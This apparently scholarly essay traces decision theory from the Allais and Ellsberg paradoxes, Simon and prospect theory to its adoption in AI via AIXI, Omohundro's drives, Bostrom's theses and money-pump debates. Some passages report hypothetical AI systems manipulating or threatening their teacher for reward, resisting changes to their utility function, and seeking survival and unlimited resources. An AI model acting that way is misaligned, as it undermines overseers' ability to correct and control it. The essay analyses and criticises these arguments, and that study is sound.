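Not everyone followed Savage. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) reports a test on 156 money managers, who dealt with financial risk for a living. Their prizes depended on how the Dow Jones index would move by the next day. In one problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a gamble that paid $25,000 after a fall or a small rise, nothing after a middling rise, and $75,000 after a large one. The other problem was the same except that both options paid nothing after a fall or a small rise, and 77% preferred the gamble. 53% of the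 managers gave both answers, which together violate independence. The prizes in both options depended on the same events, as with Savage's tickets, so the managers could have reasoned as he did.

### Ellsberg's urn

The Allais choices come with stated probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, described choices that cast doubt on the probabilities that Savage's method is supposed to reveal. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Would you rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red, or if it is black? Would you rather win $100 if it is red or yellow, or if it is black or yellow?

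Many people choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second. In both, they take the bet with known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. By Savage's definition, the first choice means that red is more probable for them than black. The second means that black or yellow is more probable for them than red or yellow. Removing yellow from both sides makes black more probable than red, which contradicts the first choice, so no set of probabilities fits both.

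In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg wrote that many reasonable people "neither wish nor tend to conform" to the postulates in such situations, yet act deliberately and follow a simple rule. Their not wishing to conform matters because Savage had granted that a considered refusal would count against his axioms. Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer a bet on a subject they know well to a bet on a chance device with matched odds, even though the odds of the first are vaguer, so people's choices reflect more than a dislike of unknown odds.

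### Search and good enough

In 1955, the American social scientist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that there was no evidence that people can or do perform the calculations the theory describes in any situation of real complexity. He suggested that they instead look through their options one at a time and take the first that is good enough.

One of his examples is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one by one, and he must answer each before he sees the next. To maximize the expected price, he would have to work backward from the last day, and on each earlier day refuse any offer below what he could expect by waiting. Suppose he has three days to sell, and each day brings one offer of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, all equally likely. On the last day he must take whatever he is offered, which is $15,000 on average. On the second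 day he should therefore refuse only $12,000, which gives him an average of $16,000 if he gets that far. So on the first day he should accept only $18,000, and the whole plan yields $16,667 on average.

A seller who always takes the first offer of at least $15,000, or the last day's offer if none reaches that, gets $16,333 on average. He loses 2% and doesn't need to know the probabilities, but he does need a sensible idea of what is good enough. Simon called this the aspiration level, and proposed that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

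This saves much more work in harder problems. Simon estimated that 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. When he searched only for a clearly won position, he could examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of the two positions he tried.

Simon's choosers can violate the axioms even when their standards stay the same. A shopper who takes the first good-enough jar of jam will pick different jars from the same shelf when the shop rearranges it. An observer who recorded only the jars on offer and the jar chosen would see conflicting preferences. Simon's choosers may also have incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither rank some pairs of options nor consider them equal. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can check whether each job is acceptable on every count without deciding how much salary a better climate is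 worth.

People don't always accept the list of options either. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options allowed and tried to invent safer ones. Savage's theory can't represent this because it starts from a fixed set of acts.

### Prospect theory as measured corrections

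The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and a revised version in 1992. Like expected utility, it uses a weighted sum of values. But it treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the person's present situation, and its weights are not the probabilities themselves.

In the 1992 version, a chance p of gaining x dollars, and otherwise nothing, has the value w(p)v(x). The study gives these functions for a typical participant:

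v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

For losses, the weights use the same formula with 0.69 in place of 0.61. The numbers are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. From these choices, Tversky and Kahneman worked out certainty equivalents. The medians for gambles over $100 were:

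| | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $100 | as good as gaining $14 | as good as gaining $78 |
| Losing $100 | as bad as losing $8 | as bad as losing $84 |

The expected values are gains of $5 and $95 in the top row and losses of $5 and $95 in the bottom row. The typical student would gamble for an unlikely gain or to avoid a likely loss, but was cautious about a likely gain or an unlikely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four tendencies. Overweighting small probabilities helps explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The students also disliked losses much more than they liked equal gains. They would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if they stood to win about $200.

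Expected utility is the special case of prospect theory in which w(p) = p and outcomes are levels of total wealth. One can therefore treat prospect theory as the old idealization with measurable corrections. In the Allais choices, the formula gives a 99% chance a weight of about 0.91, so going from 99% to certainty adds about 0.09. Going from 10% to 11% raises the weight from 0.186 to 0.195, only about a tenth as much.

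For a gamble with two possible gains, the larger prize gets the weight of its own probability. The smaller prize gets the weight of the combined probability of winning either prize, minus the larger prize's weight. Option B in the first Allais choice is then worth 0.186v(5) + 0.725v(1), where v(1) and v(5) are the values of $1 million and $5 million. Both of the usual answers fit if $5 million has between about 1.05 and 1.5 times the value of $1 million. Under expected utility, the same answers would require this ratio to be both below and above 1.1, which is impossible.

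But the measured value function doesn't satisfy this condition. It makes $5 million worth about 4.1 (5^0.88) times as much as $1 million, so a person with exactly the median numbers would gamble in both choices. The students had considered prizes of up to about $400, and the formula for the weights is a good approximation only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Prospect theory explains how the Allais pattern can arise, but numbers measured on one range of gambles don't carry over to a very different one.

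Tversky and Kahneman did not expect their formula to be accurate in detail. People have to frame a problem before they weigh the options, for example by setting a reference point, and there was no formal theory of how they do that. Individual answers were also noisy. When students valued the same gambles again days later, the correlation with their earlier answers averaged 0.55.

Carelessness over small or imaginary stakes doesn't seem to explain the main results. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students in the high-payoff condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, these students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

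### Grading a shopper

Economists who study purchases also needed a way to measure how badly a shopper fails. Afriat's 1967 test for a finite list of purchases gives only a pass or a fail. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) states the condition for passing in its modern form. If the purchases reveal a preference for bundle A over bundle B, directly or through a chain of other bundles, then whenever the shopper bought B, A must have cost at least as much as the shopper spent. A list that passes fits at least one utility function in which more is always better, and usually many.

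According to *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), conflicts between choices are very common in data on real purchases, and arguably the most common measure of their size is an index that Afriat introduced in 1973. The method counts a bundle as rejected only if it would have cost no more than some fraction e of what the shopper spent. Setting e = 1 gives the ordinary test. Lowering e removes the comparisons in which the rejected bundle was only slightly cheaper, and the index is the level of e below which no conflict remains.

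The shopper who bought coffee and tea in two different weeks spent 10 each week when the other week's bundle cost 8. For any e below 0.8, neither bundle counts as rejected, so there is no conflict. From 0.8 upward, both comparisons count and contradict each other, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the purchases are consistent with a utility maximizer who wastes up to 20% of the budget. The household in which two consistent people take turns shopping gets the same score, so the index can't distinguish waste from disagreement.

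A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what scores were possible. At the prices in that example, scores can range only from 0.5 to 1. A shopper scores 0.5 by spending everything on coffee when coffee is expensive and everything on tea when tea is expensive. A shopper who splits the money at random each week, with every split equally likely, violates the test only one time in nine, so passing it is weak evidence that a shopper has a utility function.

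*Revealed Rationality* also notes a technical flaw that lets a list fail the test and still score 1. If a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the one bought, the smallest reduction in e removes that comparison.

### Judging by predictions, or by norms

Economists gave two main reasons for continuing to use the theory despite all this. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that we should judge a theory by its predictions, however unrealistic its assumptions. He returned to an example from his 1948 work with Savage, the expert billiard player who shoots as if he had calculated the geometry. In the passage, which Evonomics reprints, Friedman says he is confident in this description because he believes players wouldn't be experts unless they could somehow get much the same result as the calculation gives.

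This is a reasonable answer to Simon's complaint that people don't do the calculations, but a poor one to Allais's evidence that people make choices the theory rules out. By Friedman's own standard, that evidence counts against the theory. A defender could reply that economists mostly want to predict prices and quantities, and that competition removes those who choose badly. Tversky and Kahneman rejected the argument from competition because, on their evidence, people can spend a lifetime in a competitive environment without learning to weigh probabilities as the theory requires. The billiard analogy doesn't help with the Allais choices either, since few people get to practice choosing between a million dollars and a gamble for five million.

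In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other leading economists were happy for others to study how people actually decide, as long as the research was not called economics.

The second defense was that the axioms are a standard for how people should choose. Many who criticized the theory as a description of behavior accepted this. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the departures they had found lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", which people would normally correct if they noticed them, and they offered prospect theory only as a description. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, proposed in 2010 that theorists should "go out and preach our classical theories". On Gilboa's definition, a way of behaving is rational for someone who doesn't want to change it after seeing it analyzed. The theory succeeds as a norm if people want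 to change their behavior once they understand the theory.

Whether they can change is a separate question. The philosopher John Broome has argued that believing in a requirement of rationality doesn't by itself give a person a way to reason toward satisfying it. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage managed it by reasoning about the tickets and prizes rather than from the axiom. He formed a new preference and found that the old one attracted him less. They add that his success doesn't show that the same reasoning would work for anyone else. They also leave open how he would have dealt with incomplete preferences, where he would have had no conflict to notice because he hadn't compared the options.

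A theory that has failed as a description can survive as a norm for as long as people find it convincing. But a norm alone doesn't predict behavior. Even if an agent notices conflicts among its preferences and wants to remove them, we still need to know whether it can and which preferences it will give up. The answers depend on the kind of agent, so evidence about one kind can't settle them for another. Even someone who fully accepts the norm may not follow it. In May 1952, Savage knew the axioms as well as anyone alive and was in Paris to defend them, but his own theory would have wrongly predicted the answers he gave at lunch.

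## 1988 to 2014: artificial intelligence adopts the rational agent

In the 1980s, many artificial intelligence researchers built expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge and use it to advise people. Many of these programs used if-then rules, which worked poorly when the specialist was unsure. Horvitz, Breese and Henrion surveyed how probabilities and utilities could help in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988). They attributed renewed interest in decision theory partly to recent work on the limits of older AI methods and partly to new ways of representing decisions that made calculations easier. Storing a probability for every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts takes about a million numbers, but if each fact depends directly on at most three others, a network that records those dependencies needs at most 160.

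An airline might use such a system to decide whether to repair or replace a faulty engine. Replacing it now costs $100,000. Trying to repair it costs $20,000, but if the repair fails, the airline must replace the engine anyway and also lose $150,000 to a delay, for a total of $270,000. If experienced mechanics estimate a 70% chance that the repair will work, its expected cost is 0.7 × 20,000 + 0.3 × 270,000 = $95,000, so the system recommends the repair. It can also show that it would recommend replacement if the chance were below 68%.

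This program contains probabilities and utilities and computes with them, so it fits even the mechanism reading of expected utility. But the mechanics supplied the probabilities and the airline supplied the costs, so the theory served a purpose close to Savage's, which was to help people make decisions that fit their own beliefs and preferences.

### A standard for designers

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, gave the theory a broader role by organizing the whole field around agents. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. The book defines a rational agent as one that uses what it has observed and what it already knows to choose the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure set by the designer.

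The textbook distinguishes four possible aims for AI researchers: to build systems that think like people, act like people, think rationally or act rationally. It favors the last, and Hutter (2012) observes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AI research increasingly does too. A designer with this aim doesn't have to copy human psychology, so the evidence that people violate the axioms is not an objection to it.

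An agent can meet this standard without containing a utility function. On a small floor, a cleaning robot that sucks up any dirt it finds and otherwise moves on may do as well as any robot could. The textbook uses explicit utilities for harder cases, such as an automated taxi that has to trade speed against safety. In both cases, the standard is a goal for designers, so a taxi that drives badly needs more work but does not refute the theory.

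### AIXI as a definition of the ideal

A designer who adopts this standard still has to supply the probabilities. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a way to do this in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. He combined decision theory with a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff had published in 1964, and named the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter holds that most or all known aspects of intelligence can be formulated as maximizing some utility function.

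AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a reward rₖ, which is a number. It assumes that some computer program q generates everything it observes, but doesn't know which program. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, so a program loses half its weight for each extra bit. If m is the last cycle, AIXI's choice in cycle k is

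aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers only the programs that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The formula alternates between averaging over what might happen and picking the best action. Like Simon's house seller, it works backward from the last cycle.

Suppose AIXI has one action left, and only two programs, of 10 and 13 bits, fit everything it has seen. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer. Action A earns a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, while action B earns 0 under the shorter and 5 under the longer. A scores 8 × 1 = 8 and B scores 1 × 5 = 5, so AIXI picks A. It would pick B if B's reward were 10 instead of 5. AIXI's utility is its total reward, so it maximizes expected value as well as expected utility, like the first of the two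 token agents.

No computer can carry out AIXI's full calculation, because infinitely many programs might fit the observations, and some programs run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that get stuck in this way. Hutter describes AIXI as "only limit-computable", which means that a computer could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but no general test would show when it had settled.

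Hutter also designed a version with limited time and program length, which considers all programs of up to l bits and runs each for t steps per cycle. The computing time grows roughly as t × 2^l. At 100 bits, enough to store about a dozen letters of text, there are more than 10³⁰ programs. Practical approximations have to reduce the computation much further. One that Hutter describes learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

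AIXI is, in Hutter's words, "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". Hutter still asks how a robot with an AIXI brain would behave in human society. He expects that it would probably improve itself, and raises the possibility that it would manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. These conclusions are about a theoretical agent, and apply to a real machine only to the extent that it resembles AIXI.

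### Omohundro turns the standard into a forecast

Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that real machines would come to resemble the rational agent whether or not anyone designed them to. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives a ten-minute version of the argument, first presented at a conference in March 2008. With details from two talks of the previous year, it goes as follows:

1. An AI system with a goal takes the actions that it expects to further the goal. Improving its own software or hardware is a very valuable action of this kind, because the benefits last for the rest of its existence.
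2. A careless change could alter the goal, which would be a disaster by the standard of the present goal. So the system will work out exactly what its goals are, even if its designers left them "buried, encoded in an algorithm".
3. Goals can conflict. A robot that is meant to play both chess and checkers must decide which to play, and a utility function is a way to weigh one against the other.
4. Some preferences waste resources. A system that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles, burning gasoline without ever being better off by its own lights. Omohundro calls such a weakness a vulnerability.
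5. A system without vulnerabilities must behave as if it maximized expected utility, with probabilities that it updates correctly as evidence comes in.
6. A self-improving system will look for its vulnerabilities and remove them, so it will approach the rational agent of economics.

Omohundro draws on economics to describe what he expects self-improving systems to become. In a talk in San Francisco in September 2007, Omohundro (2007) credits von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and the later work of Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann, and takes from them an agent whose utilities and probabilities are separate. He also borrows the rule that a well-run budget gets the same benefit from the last dollar spent on each item. He predicts that a self-improving system will divide its memory and hardware among its parts by this rule, and points out that the rule also applies to the sizes of the heart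 and lungs.

Omohundro knew that the theory describes people badly. In a November 2007 talk, he called this ironic, since economists named their rational agent *Homo economicus*, and predicted that the theory would be "an extremely good description of how AI's will behave". The reason is step 6. Omohundro tells of a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Evolution would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it corrects only the mistakes that animals make. Similarly, markets penalize only the mistakes that competitors have found. A self-improving system could look for mistakes before it makes them.

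This reasoning gives the axioms a different role. Omohundro thought it would be hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history must obey a given list of axioms, and easier to argue that violating them would leave it worse off. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losses, so step 5 needs a further argument that every violation exposes the agent to them. Philosophers later disputed that argument.

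The drive around San Francisco Bay supports only transitivity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving AI since about 2000, offered a similar argument for independence in a January 2008 blog post on the Allais choices. In Yudkowsky's version, many people prefer $24,000 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but prefer a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000. A die roll at noon has a 66% chance of ending the game. If the game continues, a switch determines whether the player gets the certain $24,000 or the gamble. Before noon, the player is comparing a 34% chance with a 33% chance, and pays a penny to set the switch to the gamble. If the game continues, the choice is between a certainty and a gamble, and the player pays another penny to set the switch back. The player loses one cent if the game ends at noon or two if it continues, and gains nothing from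 the payments.

Yudkowsky addressed this argument to human readers, as a reason to change their preferences. Using it to forecast what AI will do also requires assuming that an AI would meet such offers, or worry about meeting them, and would respond by changing its preferences instead of, say, refusing to pay for the switch.

Omohundro defends the completeness axiom by arguing that a system might face a choice between any two outcomes and would then have to choose. But an agent that is forced to choose may do so arbitrarily, and choose differently next time. The argument therefore shows only that the agent will do something in every case, not that it has a stable ranking of all outcomes.

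Omohundro also predicted that advanced systems will store an explicit utility function, rather than only act as if they had one, because a system that ranks outcomes by number can't have circular preferences. Omohundro granted in November 2007 that many AI systems did not have an explicit utility function. But the forecast gave Omohundro a new reason for the old design standard. Designers should build in a good utility function now, Omohundro argued, because otherwise the systems will eventually choose their own.

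Later work assumes a utility function from the start. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, calls the utility function the most precious part of a system. If someone tried to add checkers to the chess robot's utility function, the robot would resist, because it would then play less chess.

### From "should" to "will"

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh tested Omohundro's forecast early on, when they examined famous predictions about AI for the proceedings of a 2012 conference. In *AI prediction case study 5*, they separate a weak claim, that an AI of no special design could develop the tendencies he describes, from a strong claim, that it very likely would. They consider the weak claim nearly certain, because each step makes the AI better at achieving its goal, but they think the strong claim needs assumptions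 that Omohundro doesn't defend.

One of their objections is that an agent can be exploitable without being exploited. People buy extended warranties they don't need, but they rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly, so they have little reason to overhaul all their preferences. A perfect maximizer would regret every avoidable loss, however small, but the system in question is not yet a maximizer. Groups of agents might also agree to give up some individual rationality to get along.

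A second objection is that conversion could be dangerous by the system's own standards. A utility maximizer will sacrifice anything its utility function leaves out for the smallest gain in what the function includes, so a system that doesn't fully understand its own values might leave one out by mistake and lose it forever. This is a good reply to step 3, because the care about goals that is supposed to lead the system to write down a utility function could also lead it to delay.

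Armstrong and colleagues also point to people, who are intelligent but often don't try to become more rational, and sometimes give up mental sharpness for pleasure. A commenter on their post reasonably replied that rationality is only a means in Omohundro's argument, and a maximizer would give up some of a means to get more of an end.

Omohundro says that a system will remove its irrationalities if this is "not too expensive in terms of resources", and this condition limits his argument. Suppose that finding and fixing an inconsistency would take 10 units of computing time, and that the inconsistency has a one in 1,000 chance of ever wasting 100 units. The repair would save only 0.1 units on average, so a sensible system would leave the inconsistency alone. By this reasoning, we should expect AI systems to be coherent where mistakes are common or serious, but not everywhere.

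The argument also presupposes some of the order it predicts. It describes a system that compares possible changes to itself and adopts the better ones, which works only if the system's preferences among those changes are orderly. A system that prefers design A to design B, B to C and C to A could rewrite itself in circles, just as the driver goes around the Bay. To remove such a circle, a system has to give up one of the preferences in it. The axioms don't determine which one, just as they didn't determine which of his answers Savage should change. So even if the forecast is right about the form of an AI's preferences, we could still learn little from it about what the AI will prefer.

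Armstrong and colleagues suggest a more modest use for Omohundro's work. They compare it to supply and demand curves, which describe simplified people. Even if Omohundro's description is wrong for a particular AI, designers can explain how their system differs from it and whether the difference makes their system safer.

### What Bostrom assumes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom built on Omohundro's papers but relied less on expected utility. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis, the later step in the risk argument, is that agents with a wide range of final goals would tend to seek resources and try to survive.

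To support the first thesis, Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, which showed monstrous aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgot that it depends on the viewer's mind. An AI need not share any human motive, and could care only about counting grains of sand. If so, we can't predict its behavior by imagining ourselves in its place, which is a reason to want a theory that works for any goal.

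Bostrom's argument relies on skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which does not require coherence. An agent whose choices between lotteries violate independence can still see that it is more likely to achieve a goal for next year if it exists then. Savage, for example, could plan his journey home from Paris even though his choices at lunch had violated independence. Bostrom also allows that the orthogonality thesis might hold for systems with nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires.

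Bostrom also rejects a general version of Omohundro's step 6. A bookmaker can design a set of bets that guarantees a loss for anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. But Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and may save effort. So he sees no strong general reason for an agent to remove all incoherence from its beliefs.

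Expected utility does appear in some of Bostrom's examples, and in one it makes a large difference. Suppose an AI's goal is to make just 32 paperclips. It has made them and is 99% sure it counted correctly. A second count might make it 99.9% sure and a third 99.99%. Each count adds less than the one before but always adds something, so an expected-utility maximizer with nothing better to do will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. An agent that, like Simon's choosers, stops when the result is good enough could stop at 99%. The argument that a small goal leads to acquiring unlimited resources therefore depends on maximization in a way that the simple argument for survival does not.

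Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought both theses to a much larger audience. It discusses several ways to give an AI its values, including writing an explicit utility function and reinforcement learning. Throughout the book, Bostrom assumes that designers or training will produce an agent with final goals that guide its plans in many situations, which is a weaker assumption than coherence.

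### Utility functions by design and by training

When Omohundro and Bostrom were writing, it was natural to think of an AI's goal as something its designers had typed in. Engineers wrote chess programs with an evaluation function that gave points for pieces and good positions, and the programs searched for moves that led to high scores. Anyone could read the code to see what such a program was maximizing, and changing a number in the evaluation function would change how it played.

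Even an explicit utility function doesn't guarantee the behavior Omohundro predicted. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the possibilities its designers gave it to search. Being switched off is not a position on the board, so the program can't assign it a low score. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but the utility of Omohundro's robot is the number of games it will win in the future, and it can consider actions outside the game. Whether Omohundro's prediction applies depends on the range of outcomes and actions a system represents, and that range is much wider for a system that can write code and send messages than for a chess program.

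A trained network may have no such function to read, since it need not contain the score used to train it. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a parable from the forum LessWrong, warns against reading a goal into behavior in such cases. Its robot fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. An observer would say it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world, but if someone fits a lens that swaps blue and yellow, it fires at yellow things instead. The parable concludes that the mistake began when people started calling the machine a "blue-minimizing robot".

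Since the designers of a trained network don't write its utility function, the network would have to acquire one in training or give itself one later. Omohundro's argument concerns the second route. He describes a system that has a model of its own program and can reason about changes to any part of it. A program with a written list of preferences could find a cycle in the list and delete an entry, but a network's preferences, if it has any, are spread over billions of weights. To find its own inconsistencies, the network might have to test its choices from the outside, as psychologists tested people, and then retrain itself. Omohundro meant the argument to apply to neural networks as much as to any other design, but for them it needs the extra premise that retraining can remove one inconsistency without creating others.

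## 2015 to 2024: does avoiding sure losses require maximizing expected utility?

Omohundro's forecast depends on the claim that agents lose something by breaking the axioms. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known argument for this claim in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, written for Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He argues that a person or an AI has reason to care whether its preferences fit the axioms, because an agent whose preferences don't fit them will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that it could have had more of something it wants without giving up anything else.

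The simplest case is an agent with circular preferences. Suppose it prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and would pay more than a penny for each swap. It has an apple and a dollar. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts all three offers and has its apple back, with 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has the apple and one cent. This series of trades is called a money pump.

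Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about quantities. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them for less. If she had valued an orange at any fixed number of apples, she would have refused at least one of these trades.

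The same argument applies to probabilities. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7 will trade an apple for a bet that pays 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because they value the bet at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky describes these examples as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and refers readers to a result by the statistician Abraham Wald for the proof. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but suggests that a very capable AI would look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its remaining mistakes. However, inconsistencies that people can't spot could still make their predictions about the AI wrong.

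### What each violation can cost

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four axioms, so the argument needs a money pump for each. The fruit trades show only that preferences shouldn't go in a circle, and transitivity requires more. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but finds A and C equally good. If it starts with C, it will pay a dollar to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. It will then swap A for C if it is given a dollar, because C plus a dollar is better than A, and it ends up with C again and one dollar less.

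This pump fails if the agent has no ranking of A and C. When someone can't compare two jobs, adding a dollar to the salary of one usually doesn't make them prefer it. So this argument for transitivity assumes completeness.

Yudkowsky's argument for independence uses the switch that people with the usual Allais preferences pay a penny to set and another penny to set back. An agent that foresees the second payment can refuse to make the first, or make the first and then stick to its plan. In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of money pumps meant to work even on agents that know every offer in advance, but his pumps for transitivity and independence also assume completeness.

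Nobody has found a money pump for continuity, as the philosopher Adam Bales pointed out in 2023. Someone who violates continuity might refuse to accept any added risk of death for any sum of money. Suppose they hold a ticket that will probably pay $1,000 but might kill them. They would pay a penny to remove the danger whether it were 10%, one in a million or one in a trillion. Paying the same amount to remove ever smaller risks may be foolish, but each penny buys a little safety, so they don't face a sure loss.

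An AI could have preferences like these. Bales's example is a system built to promote wellbeing that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people. A swindler might offer it an infinite benefit for £100, but the system would have to consider that the swindler could be lying and that the £100 might do more good elsewhere.

The theory would lose little by giving up continuity. Someone who pays a penny to avoid a one in a trillion chance of death could be an ordinary maximizer of expected value who considers death as bad as losing $10 billion. Any finite list of such payments is consistent with some large enough dollar value for death, so an observer could never detect a violation of continuity. Mathematicians also have versions of the theory without continuity, in which each outcome gets several utilities in order of priority, and lower-priority utilities only break ties.

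### Bales's three premises

Bales breaks the argument that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximizer into three premises, and rejects all of them:

- Exploitability: for each axiom, a money pump can catch any agent that violates it. Bales considers this false, or at least unsupported, because of continuity.
- Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Bales thinks that complete protection would probably cost more than it was worth.
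- Informativeness: it helps us predict an AI's actions to know that it behaves as if it maximized expected utility. Bales considers this false unless we also know something about its utility function, because any behavior maximizes some utility function.

The case for Avoidance is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will do a great deal of work to make AI more capable, and that being exploitable makes an agent less capable. Bales responds with the example of company boards, which face strong competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

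| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

The board prefers X to Y by two votes to one, Y to Z by two to one, and Z to X by two to one. In principle, someone could pump the board for money, as with the agent and the fruit. Companies keep their boards anyway, so either such exploitation is rare or voting has benefits that make up for it.

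To exploit an AI's circular preferences, someone would have to know about them and control the relevant goods. They would also have to find this easier than lying to the AI or using information it lacks. An AI that satisfied every axiom could still lose all its money to a fraudster, so teaching it about fraud might be a better use of effort than making it coherent.

The repair can also be bad by the system's current preferences. Suppose an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is designing its successor. If it removes the cycle by making the successor prefer A to C, the successor will pay to replace C with A. The present AI prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor will be paying for a worse outcome.

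Bales concludes that pressure to be capable will push AI systems partway toward expected-utility maximization, mostly in situations they often face or where exploitation is a serious risk. This seems right, and it is close to what follows from Omohundro's condition that a repair must be worth making.

### An egg, a dollar and a wedding album

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, attacks the argument through completeness. The title denies something specific. Thornley accepts that there are money pumps and that the theorems of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage are true. What he denies is that any theorem shows that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. He goes through the results that writers on AI safety have cited, which include these:

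| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems | Preferences that obey the axioms fit expected-utility maximization | Any mention of losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any mention of losses or preferences |
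| Wald's complete class theorem | Undominated ways of choosing maximize expected utility for some probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete, which it assumes |

An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If you found them equally good, adding a dollar to the egg would make you choose it. If you still had no preference with the dollar added, your preferences are incomplete. No utility function fits such preferences, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, although you prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

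Agents like this might be vulnerable to a money pump. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but does not rank B against either. It starts with A.

1. A trader offers B for A. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers A− for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

If it accepts both offers, it has the egg but has lost the dollar. If it tosses a coin to decide on each offer, this happens one time in four.

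The agent with the fruit preferred what it was offered at every step. Here, the agent's preferences allow the trades but don't require them, so it can also follow a rule that Thornley proposes: never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has traded the egg and the dollar for the album, it must keep the album when offered the egg alone. An agent that follows this rule and otherwise tosses coins will end up with the egg and the dollar (A) half the time, the album (B) half the time, and never the egg alone (A−).

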